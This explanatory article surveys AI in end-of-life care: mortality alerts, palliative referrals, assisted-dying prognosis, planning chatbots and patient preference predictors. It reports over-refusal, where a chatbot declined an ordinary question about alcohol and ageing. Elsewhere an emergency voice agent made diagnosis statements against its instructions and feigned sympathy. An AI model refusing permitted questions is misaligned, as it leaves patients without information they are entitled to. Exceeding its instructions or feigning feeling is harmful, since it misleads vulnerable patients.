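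One experiment suggests that more accurate prognoses may not be enough to change what clinicians recommend. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 oncologists read about three invented patients with advanced lung cancer and estimated how long each would live. They then saw an estimate from a hypothetical algorithm, which the researchers had designed to agree with their benchmark. The share of accurate answers rose from 55% to about 76%, but the oncologists were hardly any more likely to recommend advance care planning or palliative care. Katherine Courtright, who leads research on another Penn model, said in Relias Media's *Many More Palliative Care Consults With Predictive Analytics* that predictive models "on their own do not improve care".

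Reminders also have a limit. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports on 4,450 patients above the same 10% threshold, whose clinicians were all already getting the text messages. Over six months, 11.2% of patients had a documented conversation if their clinicians got only the texts. Adding peer comparisons for the clinicians and a short questionnaire for the patients raised this to 14.1%. More than 80% of the patients still had no conversation on record, although some may have had one that nobody wrote down. Reluctance among patients does not seem to explain this, since 88% of those who answered the questionnaire wanted to know "all the details". Only 17.4% of the flagged patients died during the study, so a doctor who put off the conversation could usually still have had it later.

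### From reminders to default referrals

More recent projects have tried to rely less on a busy oncologist deciding to act. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at 15 clinics in Tennessee with 562 patients who had advanced lung or digestive cancers. The software gave patients points for risk factors listed in national guidelines, a much simpler method than machine learning. At the clinics with the new system, clinicians had 48 hours to decline a palliative care referral, and those who declined were asked why. Otherwise the referral went ahead, and a nurse phoned the patient to offer a visit.

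Within 12 weeks, 44% of these patients had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% at the other clinics. Among those who died, 6.5% had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1%. Survival was about the same in both groups, which is some reassurance to anyone who fears that an algorithm might steer patients into giving up too soon. The researchers found no improvement in quality of life, though only about half of those who answered the initial survey answered a later one.

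The trial suggests that follow-up after an alert may matter more than how sophisticated the prediction is. A points score followed up by a nurse greatly increased palliative care visits, whereas Takvorian and colleagues found that only about 8% of patients in each arm of their trial got a palliative care referral. In a 2026 study of 380 patients, *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care*, oncologists had to complete a digital assessment at each visit. Within 24 weeks, 21% of patients got a referral, compared with 20% before the system was introduced, although some referrals came earlier.

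Hospitals are applying the same idea to inpatients. In May 2026, Mayo Clinic and the company Bayesian Health announced a tool that looks for unmet needs, such as pain or a lack of support for the family carer. It uses more than 300 variables, according to CAPC's *How Mayo Clinic Adopted an Innovative AI Tool for Palliative Care Utilization*. Mayo reports that in a randomised trial of an earlier version, timely palliative care referrals rose by 44% and readmissions within 60 days fell by 25%. Mayo has a financial interest in the technology and is still monitoring the results of the new version.

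Looking for patients' needs avoids a weakness of models that predict mortality. A patient may be close to death and already well cared for, or years from death and in great pain. When Courtright's team piloted a mortality model called Palliative Connect, the doctors in charge declined about 43% of the consultations it triggered. Penn Medicine reports that some felt they were already meeting the patient's needs, or that the patient had none that called for a specialist.

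A much larger trial is under way. The University of Pennsylvania's *Comparing Optimized Models of Primary And Specialist Services for Palliative Care* describes plans for 48 hospitals and more than 78,000 inpatients, all with a predicted risk of at least 70% of dying within a year. At some hospitals, software will order a specialist consultation for each of these patients unless a clinician cancels it. At others, clinicians with extra training will get an alert prompting them to record whether they have dealt with the patient's palliative needs themselves. A comparison group will get usual care, but patients in any group with a predicted risk of 95% or more will get the specialist consultation by default. The registry entry on Syfrah (2025) lists enrolment as starting in February 2026 and data collection for the main results as ending in November 2029.

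Some hospitals have adopted mortality predictions without waiting for this kind of evidence. Various medical centres use an index sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, to predict death within a year. In *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025) tested the index on patients with metastatic cancer. They knew of no earlier independent validation.

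### A screening test for dying

Kathryn Huber, Matthew DeCamp and colleagues interviewed 45 palliative care providers at four academic medical centres about these tools. Kusterbeck (2025) reports in *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults* that the providers saw AI prognosis as a form of screening for the end of life. The comparison is useful because screening has familiar problems. It produces false alarms, and it is worth doing only if someone can help the people it identifies.

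The researchers drew four principles from the interviews: the use of AI prognosis should be based on evidence, account for opportunity cost, distribute costs and benefits fairly, and respect people and their dignity.

The evidence has to come from patients like those the hospital treats. Huber points out that some models are more accurate for certain groups, such as people with cancer, so Helen's lung doctor could learn little from Penn's results. The use of staff time is also a serious concern, because alerts do not create palliative care specialists. In the illustrative clinic, lowering the threshold to 5% would take 140 hours if each extra conversation lasted an hour, and those hours might do more good for patients who are already in pain. Huber expects more patients to be offered palliative care, but sees a challenge in rural and underserved areas, where specialists are scarce. If the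 alerts go out everywhere but only city hospitals can act on them, the benefits will not be fairly shared.

On dignity, Huber warns clinicians not to focus so much on the score that they neglect the patient's quality of life, family and spiritual needs. DeCamp asks whether everyone who can open the medical record should see the score, or only the palliative care team. Mika Hamer, who worked on the same study, found deep concern that others could use this sensitive data against patients. In the University of Maryland School of Public Health's *In matters of life and death, AI brings significant pros and cons*, she gives the example of a health insurer using a prognosis to deny care. A false alarm that would otherwise take up an hour of a doctor's time could then lead to a patient losing her treatment.

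If doctors begin to treat the score as final, it can also become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. When doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, the patient dies, and the death becomes new data that appears to confirm the prediction. A reminder to talk carries less of this risk because it does not recommend stopping treatment, but the risk grows if hospitals start using the same score to decide who gets intensive care.

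Alerts about suicidality can put more pressure on the clinician. Kusterbeck describes a hypothetical case, written for ethics consultants, in which software rates a patient as a high suicide risk and recommends a psychiatric hold. The patient's doctor disagrees. Hospital policy leaves the decision to the doctor, who worries about being liable for ignoring the software. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, could also lead clinicians to follow such a recommendation. An alert recommending only that somebody see the patient today would leave more room for judgment.

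### Could a score establish a six-month prognosis?

Many assisted-dying laws require a prognosis, often of six months or less, so a hospital that already calculates the risk of death within 180 days might seem to have the answer. Doctors could use help with these predictions. *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* (Orlovic, Droney and colleagues, 2023), the London study that Lord Stevens cited in the House of Lords, found that 37% of the patients whom clinicians expected to live for "months" lived for more than a year. The figure was 43% among patients who, like Helen, had respiratory disease.

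Doctors do better when they only have to predict whether a patient will survive for about six months. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists made predictions for 200 patients and were right about survival to 24 weeks for 72% of them. Their confidence in a prediction was not significantly related to its accuracy, which is a problem for any law that relies on a doctor feeling sure.

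Nahm, Stockler and Kiely (2022), in *Voluntary assisted dying*, looked at what Australian laws of the time required. They pooled six studies of people with advanced cancer and found 182 patients whose oncologists expected them to live less than six months. Of these patients, 127 (70%) died within that time. Whether that accuracy is sufficient depends on the law's wording. Western Australia required that death within six months be likely "on the balance of probabilities", which suggests a probability just above 50%. Victoria required that death be expected within a period "not exceeding 6 months", which could suggest near certainty.

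Nahm and colleagues report that 5% to 10% of patients live more than three times as long as their oncologist's estimate, which is meant as the median for similar patients. So a doctor who has to be about 90% sure that a patient will die within six months would need to estimate survival at two months or less. Many people who will die within six months would not meet that standard.

Brendel believes AI has started to outperform physicians at prognosis, though Orlovic and colleagues noted in 2023 that no prognostic tool had consistently beaten clinicians. Even with a good model, a clinic would face the trade-off in the table. If the illustrative clinic treated a risk above 50% as proof of a six-month prognosis, it would accept 30 patients, ten of whom would have lived longer, and turn away 50 who would have died within six months. Those errors may be tolerable for a reminder, but in assisted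 dying the ten could lose months or years of life, and the 50 could lose a choice the law meant them to have.

Such a model would also be hard to check. The hospital could follow the patients it turned away and count how many died within six months. But once a patient has had an assisted death, nobody can know how long she would otherwise have lived, so the most serious errors would never appear in the data. Developers could test the model on patients who had not asked for assisted dying, but those who ask may differ from them. Nahm and colleagues say their own figures have this limitation, because people in cancer trials probably live longer than people who seek assisted dying.

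A doctor assessing Helen could still reasonably consult a score tested on patients with her disease, and would have to explain any large disagreement with it. The doctor could not learn from the score how sure the law requires them to be. With a 60% risk of dying within six months, Helen might have qualified under Western Australia's wording but not under Victoria's. Nahm and colleagues want legislators to state the probability they have in mind, which would help doctors whether or not they use a model.

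## The case for AI that talks with patients about their wishes

An alert helps only if the doctor who gets it finds time to talk with the patient, and in the cancer trials most flagged patients still had no conversation on record. Some researchers therefore want AI to ask patients about their wishes. A patient would tell the software what matters to her, correct its summary and take it to a doctor, who would still discuss treatment with her.

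Many people might benefit. *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences* (Lin and Horowitz, 2025) reports that 31% of US adults surveyed had a living will or other advance directive, including 44% of people in their sixties and 64% of people in their seventies. Among those aged 70 or over, 78% of people with upper incomes had a directive, compared with 59% of those with lower incomes. Directives are much rarer in South Korea, where *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* reports a rate of 11.1% among older people.

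Families often don't know either. In the US survey, 66% of parents aged 65 or over said they had told their adult children what medical care they would want, but only half of the younger adults with parents that age said a parent had told them. The two groups came from different families, so the figures need not match, but some parents have probably been less clear than they think.

Clinicians have little time for these conversations. According to Rahman and colleagues, emergency clinicians average about 16 minutes of direct contact with a patient, while the standard guide to a serious illness conversation often takes more than 20. *‘It’s given us the opportunity’* describes a British programme that sets aside a 30-minute double clinic appointment for each conversation.

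Having an advance directive on file seems to affect the care patients receive near the end of life. *Advance Directives Work* (2026) summarises a study that compared patients aged 65 or over who had a directive on record for at least six months before they died with those who had none. Patients with a directive were less likely to receive potentially burdensome treatment in their last six months (19.9% against 26.8%) and less likely to die in hospital (23.2% against 32.1%). Some of the difference may exist because people who write directives already want less treatment.

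Funer and Hempeler (2026) add a moral argument in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. An advance directive is evidence of what a patient would want, but it is also a decision that authorises others to act for her. Even an accurate prediction can't give that authorisation. They conclude that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people state their wishes as into predicting them afterwards.

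Supporters also hope that some people will speak more freely to a machine. A 60-year-old woman in one study said she didn't know how to speak for herself, but the AI gave her words for what she was feeling. Others thought it might help elderly parents who refuse to discuss death with their children. This is plausible for some patients, but the evidence is limited, and many people say they would rather talk to a person.

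### Answering questions about lawful options

The argument from access to information is that patients have a right to choose among their legal options, and they can't use that right if they don't know what the options are or have been misled about them. A patient who lives where assisted dying is legal and asks a chatbot whether she could qualify should therefore get an accurate answer. People who oppose the law can accept this too, because a patient who misunderstands the law may make a worse decision, whether she chooses assisted dying or decides against it.

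Governments already give patients information about assisted dying. The Queensland government tells them that it is one of several choices at the end of life, and that asking about it does not affect their access to palliative care. A patient who fears losing that access might never ask her doctor, but she might ask a chatbot. NSW Health's *First request patient information guide* (2023) explains the process and the eligibility criteria to people who have formally asked a doctor for assisted dying. The department revised the guide in February 2026, so a chatbot relying on the old version could give outdated advice. To answer well, a chatbot would say which jurisdiction its answer applies to, point to the official guide and explain what palliative care could offer.

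The argument covers only what the patient asks. If Helen asks how to relieve breathlessness, the argument doesn't justify a chatbot bringing up assisted dying, especially since the wording and order of options can shift people's choices. It also doesn't settle how a chatbot should respond when the person asking may be suicidal.

Refusing to answer also has drawbacks. An AI system over-refuses when it declines a request it could properly have answered, or responds to it as a crisis. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), one user described chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age and being told by the system that it couldn't give medical advice. Both the users and the mental health professionals in that study wanted chatbots to ask what a person meant before refusing.

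CAPC's *Evaluating the performance of large language models on palliative care test questions* reports that ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 96% of a palliative care quiz correctly. Three directors of specialist training programmes, who didn't know which explanations came from AI, preferred the AI's to those in the existing answer key. But these were multiple-choice questions for clinicians, and patients need answers they can follow. In *Performance of Three Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agents in Defining End-of-Life Care Terms* (2025), physicians scored three early chatbots' definitions of terms such as "actively dying", and average accuracy ranged from 7.5 to 9 out of 10. The definitions were at a college reading level, and the chatbots' references scored only 3 for credibility.

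Other tests were less encouraging. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 audit of five chatbots, though the questions covered subjects such as vaccines and nutrition, not palliative care. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave biased answers to a substantial proportion of questions designed to expose bias, including some on advance care planning.

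Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the error rates are probably out of date. But models that know more may still give biased or hard-to-read answers. None of these tests was designed to measure answers about assisted-dying law, where an answer that is correct in one state may be wrong in another. A health department could run such a test fairly cheaply, using its own patient guide as the answer key.

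### Five questions in an emergency department

ED GOAL-AI is the closest thing so far to a working version of this role. Rahman and colleagues tested the voice agent on 55 emergency patients, who were 74 years old on average and 89% White. Twenty qualified because they had heart failure, chronic lung or kidney disease, or metastatic cancer, but the other 35 qualified only because they were at least 70. Most participants may therefore have found the questions less painful than someone in Helen's position would.

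The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small open language model, on 500 synthetic conversations based on transcripts of real ones, which clinical researchers had checked. One program turned the patient's speech into text, the model wrote a reply, and another program read it aloud, 10% more slowly than usual. The system also allowed longer pauses than normal.

The agent asked patients about a good day and about what would matter if time became short. It also asked what they understood about their medical problems, what mattered most in their future care, and whether they had talked with those closest to them about what care they would accept if they got sicker. It acknowledged each answer before moving on, and could ask up to two follow-up questions if the answer was brief or unclear.

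Fifty-two patients rated the agent "completely respectful", though only 36 gave it the top rating for ease of conversation. On a five-point scale of how well they felt heard and understood, patients gave the agent 4.25 on average and their doctors 4.49. The difference could have been due to chance, but the study was too small to show that the two are equal. Patients may also have rated the agent higher out of politeness, since research staff stayed with them during the conversation.

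Six conversations were not completed. One patient asked to stop, clinical care interrupted another, and technical faults ended the other four. In one of those four, the agent made statements about a diagnosis, despite its instructions. The researchers traced the faults to how the software stored the earlier part of the conversation, and saw no more after fixing it. All the faults occurred in the first 23 conversations, which leaves about 32 without one. That is encouraging, but 32 conversations are too few to rule out a fault that occurs once in every 20.

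The agent also handled emotion badly at times. When some seriously ill patients became tearful, it replied with phrases such as "I completely understand". Doctors learn to say something like "I can only imagine" instead, which doesn't claim to share the patient's experience. Even that phrase is questionable from a machine. It would be more honest for the agent to acknowledge that the subject is upsetting and offer to pause or fetch a nurse. That would avoid feigning sympathy, though it would not satisfy people who think a dying patient is owed real concern.

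Patients who became distressed could stop, and a physician trained in these conversations would then attend to them. The study therefore can't show what would happen to someone who used the agent alone at home. A cautious hospital would offer the agent only when a staff member could come at once.

To protect patients' privacy, the researchers ran the model locally instead of sending conversations to an outside company. The limited computing power available locally made the conversation less natural. Helen would not have this privacy protection if she told a public chatbot the same things.

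The study had no comparison group, and it measured patients' opinions of the conversation, not whether it changed their care. The researchers based the agent on a nurse-led version that was tested in a randomised trial with 141 patients. *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* reports that the nurse-led version led clinicians to document more conversations later, but did not significantly increase patients' self-reported engagement in planning. Even if the AI matched the nurses, the benefit to patients might be modest.

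### Rehearsing decisions with an agent

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore to train an AI agent, ACPAgent, as if it might one day speak for them. The participants were aged 41 to 68 and mostly well educated, and most had experienced life-limiting illness, either their own or a relative's. Six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

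Participants first told the agent which activities they valued and what they wanted from care, such as avoiding suffering or not being a burden. They also rated from 1 to 10 how they would trade a longer life against pain and against cost. They then decided whether they would want CPR, the attempt to restart a stopped heart, in each of five scenarios. The first scenario involved a treatable illness, and the last involved a patient with weeks to live whose relatives disagreed.

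Participants saw the agent's recommendation and reasons only after making their own decision. They then said whether they agreed and what the agent had overlooked, and the software added their latest answers to the agent's instructions for the next scenario. The researchers were simulating the experience of training an agent, and the underlying model, GPT-4o, did not change.

Participants agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations, or 86.7%. But in nine of those cases, they accepted a recommendation that was the opposite of what they had first chosen. The agent matched people's own first choices in only 56 cases, or 75%. Because the participants often chose alike, that is only three more than the 53 that someone who knew nothing about the individuals would have matched by giving the majority's answer to each scenario.

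The study doesn't show whether the nine reversals were good or bad. Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's detailed reasoning helped people reflect, but it may also have talked them out of a choice they had good reasons for. One participant, by contrast, complained that the agent was too agreeable and should have challenged him more.

The study also shows how quickly a record can go out of date. Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one stated preference during a single workshop. What they valued in daily life stayed fairly stable, but their goals for care and their views on pain and cost changed more. One woman lowered both of her trade-off ratings from 5 to 1 after a scenario about long-term dependency and the cost of a nursing home. The cases were simplified and most participants were middle-aged, so the study offers little evidence of how a dying patient's wishes would change.

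### What people would and would not hand over

Participants were interested in an agent that could help them work out their wishes, explain how those wishes applied to a treatment and start difficult family conversations. One woman wanted her mother to use it so that she herself would not have to guess her mother's wishes and feel guilty afterwards. A man recalled panicking in his mother's last hours and telling the doctor the opposite of what she had wanted. A clear record might have helped him if someone had shown it to him then.

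Participants disagreed about whether to give the agent authority. One woman would have trusted it more than relatives who wanted her kept alive whatever happened. But a man who had agreed with it in four of the five scenarios said a bot could not make a decision about life support. Another participant trusted the agent she had trained and still wanted a human witness: "It's just so cold when it's just me and the bot." Others worried about hackers, or wanted to know who owned the system and what interests the owner had.

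Sim and colleagues think the most feasible role for AI over the next five to ten years is as an advocate that would repeat and explain a patient's wishes without replacing human oversight. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give the AI's account if the family remembers those wishes differently.

*What Does a Chatbot Know About Life?* (2026), a larger survey of 203 adults, 75 of whom had life-limiting illnesses, found a similar limit. Respondents were open to using chatbots for information and practical tasks, but strongly preferred people for personal or emotional conversations. They were more comfortable with a chatbot that was transparent, used text and worked alongside healthcare providers.

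This seems to conflict with the finding that emergency patients approved of a voice agent that asked them personal questions. People may find such a conversation easier than they expect, or those who agreed to try it may have been the ones who didn't mind. Either way, hospitals should let patients refuse the AI and still have the conversation with a person.

### Building a planning conversation

Suppose Helen has not yet discussed any of this with her doctor, and her clinic sends her a planning tool before her next appointment. The tool first tells her that it is an AI and explains who will see her answers and how to reach a nurse. It asks about her life before mentioning any treatment, and Helen says a good day means doing the crossword in the garden with her daughter.

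Asked what matters most in her future care, Helen types that she doesn't want to be a burden. A poor system would record that she wants less treatment. This one asks what being a burden would mean to her. Helen explains that she doesn't want her daughter to give up her job to nurse her, but she would accept paid carers, and would go back to hospital if it might get her home again. (Had she written that she couldn't go on, the tool would have needed to find out whether she was in danger and bring in a person.)

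To check her understanding, the tool next asks Helen to explain in her own words what a breathing machine does, and she replies that it would cure her lungs. The tool tells her that the machine supports breathing while doctors treat the cause of a crisis, but doesn't cure chronic lung disease. When she asks about her chances of coming off the machine, the tool says this is a question for her doctor and adds it to the list for her appointment.

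Helen then says she would accept the machine for a few days but not for months. When the tool asks about the time in between, she says she doesn't know, and her summary records all three answers. A yes-or-no form would hide these distinctions. Some of Sim and colleagues' participants disliked having to answer yes or no about CPR because their real answer depended on the circumstances.

The draft also includes a statement that Helen would rather die than live in a nursing home. She has never said this, so she deletes it and writes that she would hate to leave her garden but would want to talk about it first. Her doctor receives the corrected summary with the date, her own words and the two matters still open. The doctor reads it back to her and asks whether anything has changed before adding it to her record. Without these steps, a doctor in an emergency might mistake a tidy paragraph for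 a settled decision when Helen was still making up her mind.

Other tools already include parts of this design. *Empowering Older Patients in Advance Care Planning* describes MyCare, an online planning tool without a chatbot. It has separate sections on the patient's life, goals, difficult treatments and the abilities she considers critical. In a hospital study, researchers sent the answers to the patients' doctors. *Evaluation of a Novel Goals-of-Care Discussion Priming Tool (MyCare)* reports that patients took a median of 32 minutes, and that 19 out of 25 said the tool helped them understand what mattered most to them. ED GOAL-AI takes four and a half minutes on average, which suits an emergency department but is a short time to settle a directive.

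There is better evidence that a chatbot can prepare a doctor for a consultation, though not for one about dying. In a randomised trial with 2,069 patients, a chatbot took the patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Doctors also thought care was better coordinated. In end-of-life care, the purpose of saving time would be to discuss the questions the patient had left open.

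Trials of planning chatbots are at an early stage. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Hong Kong that combines a chatbot with advice from nurses. The pilot is for relatives of nursing home residents, because older Chinese people often leave such decisions to their adult children. The team has published its plan but no results. In *A Large Language Model–Driven System for Advance Care Planning Training* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), clinicians use AI to practise these conversations, and people would still conduct the real ones.

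A chatbot should also be compared with simpler methods. NIH Collaboratory's *Video Decision Aid and Clinician Communication Training Boost Advance Care Planning* (2025) reports a randomised trial in cancer clinics, where showing patients a video and training their clinicians increased documented planning. Unlike a video, a chatbot could ask Helen what she means by a burden, but it might also invent a diagnosis.

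An increase in completed planning documents would not be enough to show that any of these methods works. Mass General Brigham's *Emergency department intervention boosts advance care planning* notes a long-standing concern that recorded wishes may not reliably lead to the care patients wanted. To test a planning chatbot properly, researchers would have to follow its users until they could no longer decide for themselves, then compare the treatment they received with what they had asked for.

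## The case for AI that predicts the wishes of patients who cannot speak

Many patients lose the ability to decide before they have recorded what they want. Funer and Hempeler cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked capacity when they faced an important treatment decision. Somebody else then has to choose for them, usually by trying to work out what they would have chosen (substituted judgement). Supporters of preference predictors point to evidence that relatives often get this wrong and that the task distresses them. They want software to give families and doctors a better estimate.

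### How often surrogates get it wrong

Surrogates are usually said to predict patients' treatment wishes correctly 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes the systematic review of 16 studies that produced this figure. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or CPR if they lost capacity, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke had left the patient in a coma for months with little chance of waking, and the question was whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stopped. In total, the studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates.

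According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, surrogates in the review correctly predicted patients' wishes 79% of the time in scenarios involving the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time in scenarios involving dementia. Helen's daughter would probably answer a question about Helen's lungs more accurately than one about a condition neither of them has lived with.

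All these figures come from imagined situations, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient what they would want. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real emergencies, when they are grieving and short of time. A better prediction also might not change what some surrogates decide, because they aren't trying to predict the patient's wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

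In the review, surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* notes that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. One exception is a 1994 study of 50 pairs, listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate. Leaving the decision to physicians doesn't solve the problem either, since several studies in the review found that they were even less accurate than surrogates.

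Besides the risk of error, making these decisions can distress surrogates. Funer and Hempeler cite research in which surrogates reported stress, guilt and lasting doubt about whether they had made the right decision.

### Predicting from people like the patient

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed the patient preference predictor (PPP). Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experience of illness, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which preferences. If Helen were unconscious, a doctor could enter her characteristics and medical situation and learn, for instance, that 70% of people like her would accept a breathing machine.

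Rid and Wendler described three ways of using the prediction. The doctor and the surrogate could discuss it. The hospital could treat it as a weak default and follow it unless the surrogate objected. Or the hospital could treat it as a strong default and follow it unless somebody had a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values. Helen's daughter could ignore the prediction in the first case, but would have to argue against it in the third.

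A very crude forerunner had already predicted patients' wishes as accurately as human surrogates. Shalowitz and colleagues used US surveys to devise a rule which assumes that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because the scenarios available for this comparison were easier. The rule ignored who the patient was, so knowing the patient gave surrogates no overall advantage in these scenarios.

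### Predicting from the patient's own words

Critics objected that even an accurate PPP would treat Helen as a member of a group. Most members of her church might want every treatment, for example, while she does not. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

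The data could include emails, blog posts, social media, medical records, interviews and the patient's answers to questions about hypothetical treatment choices. Ideally, the patient would decide in advance which of these the system could use. If the patient hasn't done so, a surrogate might have to consent.

A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller collection of text. The software gives the model a passage from one of Helen's emails, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word she wrote, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make her word more likely. After many adjustments, the model tends to continue a text as Helen would. The developers hope it will then answer a question about a breathing machine as she would have.

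The system would produce a predicted preference, perhaps with reasons. Some versions might write it in the patient's own style, which could be very upsetting for Helen's daughter to read and would make a guess sound like something the patient had said. A neutral summary would avoid both problems. Earp and colleagues want surrogates and clinicians to treat the prediction as one piece of evidence and to remain responsible for the decision. They would also let families decline to use the system, unless the patient was known to want it.

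### What researchers have built

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype of the P4, though some of them were working on one. The closest thing to a tested predictor uses survey data and more conventional machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues used answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information likely to be in a medical record, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two of the researchers, had earlier argued that the P4 would not respect patients' autonomy.

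Other researchers have tested general language models without fine-tuning them. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 predicted people's choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy after seeing some of their other answers. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a current model might do better.

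The National University of Singapore is also developing P4. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its users. The Singapore workshop with ACPAgent produced the same figure. If the P4 figure comes from that workshop, it measures how often people accepted the agent's advice, not how often the agent predicted their first choices.

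Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a computer scientist who works with UW Medicine in Seattle, calls these systems "AI surrogates." In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), he sets out what a fair one would require and notes that no hospital has yet put one into clinical use. The paper is conceptual, and he does not test a system in it.

### Why accuracy can mislead

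Suppose 1,000 unconscious patients need a treatment, and a predictor correctly identifies 85% of those who would want it and 85% of those who would refuse it. The table shows the results if few patients would refuse and if half would. The figures are illustrative.

| | 10% would refuse | 50% would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's overall accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy of always assuming "would accept" | 90% | 50% |
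| Patients predicted to refuse | 220 | 500 |
| Of these, would really have refused | 85 (39%) | 425 (85%) |
| Of these, would have wanted treatment | 135 (61%) | 75 (15%) |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would refuse treatment, and that a predictor is 85% accurate both for them and for the patients who want it. The predictor would be less accurate overall than assuming, with no knowledge of the patients, that everyone wants treatment. It would identify 85 of the 100 patients who would refuse, while that assumption would miss them all. But most of its predictions of refusal would be wrong, and a hospital that acted on all of them would withhold treatment from 135 people who wanted it. If patients were evenly divided, about 85% of the same predictor's predictions of refusal would be right.

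In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) asked 200 emergency patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. The patients' surrogates predicted the answer correctly 96% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time, because 195 of the patients said yes. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

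The same question applies to the Swiss result. An accuracy of 70.6% would be a real improvement if half of the participants wanted CPR, but if 75% did, predicting that everyone wanted it would be more accurate. The comparison with partners avoids part of this problem, because the model and the partners predicted the same people's answers. Still, anyone deciding whether to use the model would need to know how often it was right when it predicted that a person would refuse CPR.

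Earp and colleagues also rely on a Stanford and Google DeepMind study, in which AI agents based on two-hour interviews predicted how the interviewees would answer survey questions. They say accuracy of about 85% would be much better than that of most surrogates. But the agents' accuracy was 85% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, the agents would have been right 68% of the time, the same as the usual figure for surrogates. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the study asked about social attitudes, among other things, while surrogates were predicting treatment choices.

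Even a reliable probability doesn't settle what to do, because one kind of error may be worse than the other. Ahmad argues that wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation is worse than wrongly predicting that they would accept it, since doctors and families can still reconsider a treatment they have started. He suggests training the model to avoid wrong predictions of refusal more strongly.

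The model can estimate the probability *p* that Helen would refuse treatment, but people have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose that withholding treatment from someone who wanted it is nine times as bad as treating someone who would have refused. The expected harm is then 9 × (1 − *p*) for withholding treatment and *p* for giving it, so withholding is better only if *p* is above 90%. Someone who thinks months of unwanted life support are almost as bad as an unwanted death would set a much lower threshold.

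Groups may also differ for reasons that aren't recorded in a model's data. Ahmad notes that Black patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation. Some of this difference may come from values that predictions should reflect, and some may come from mistrust of hospitals or poor communication. Forcing the model to predict refusal equally often for both groups could override real preferences, but letting it reproduce the existing pattern could preserve the effects of past mistreatment.

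### Marchegiani's dilemma

Beatrice Marchegiani, an ethicist at Oxford, thinks the P4 has a problem that better accuracy wouldn't solve. The P4 is meant to predict the patient's choice correctly and to base that prediction on the patient's own values. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that it can do both only if the patient's data contain evidence about the decision. If they do, people should read that evidence directly. If they don't, the model relies on patterns from its general training, like a PPP, but its prediction seems specific to the patient.

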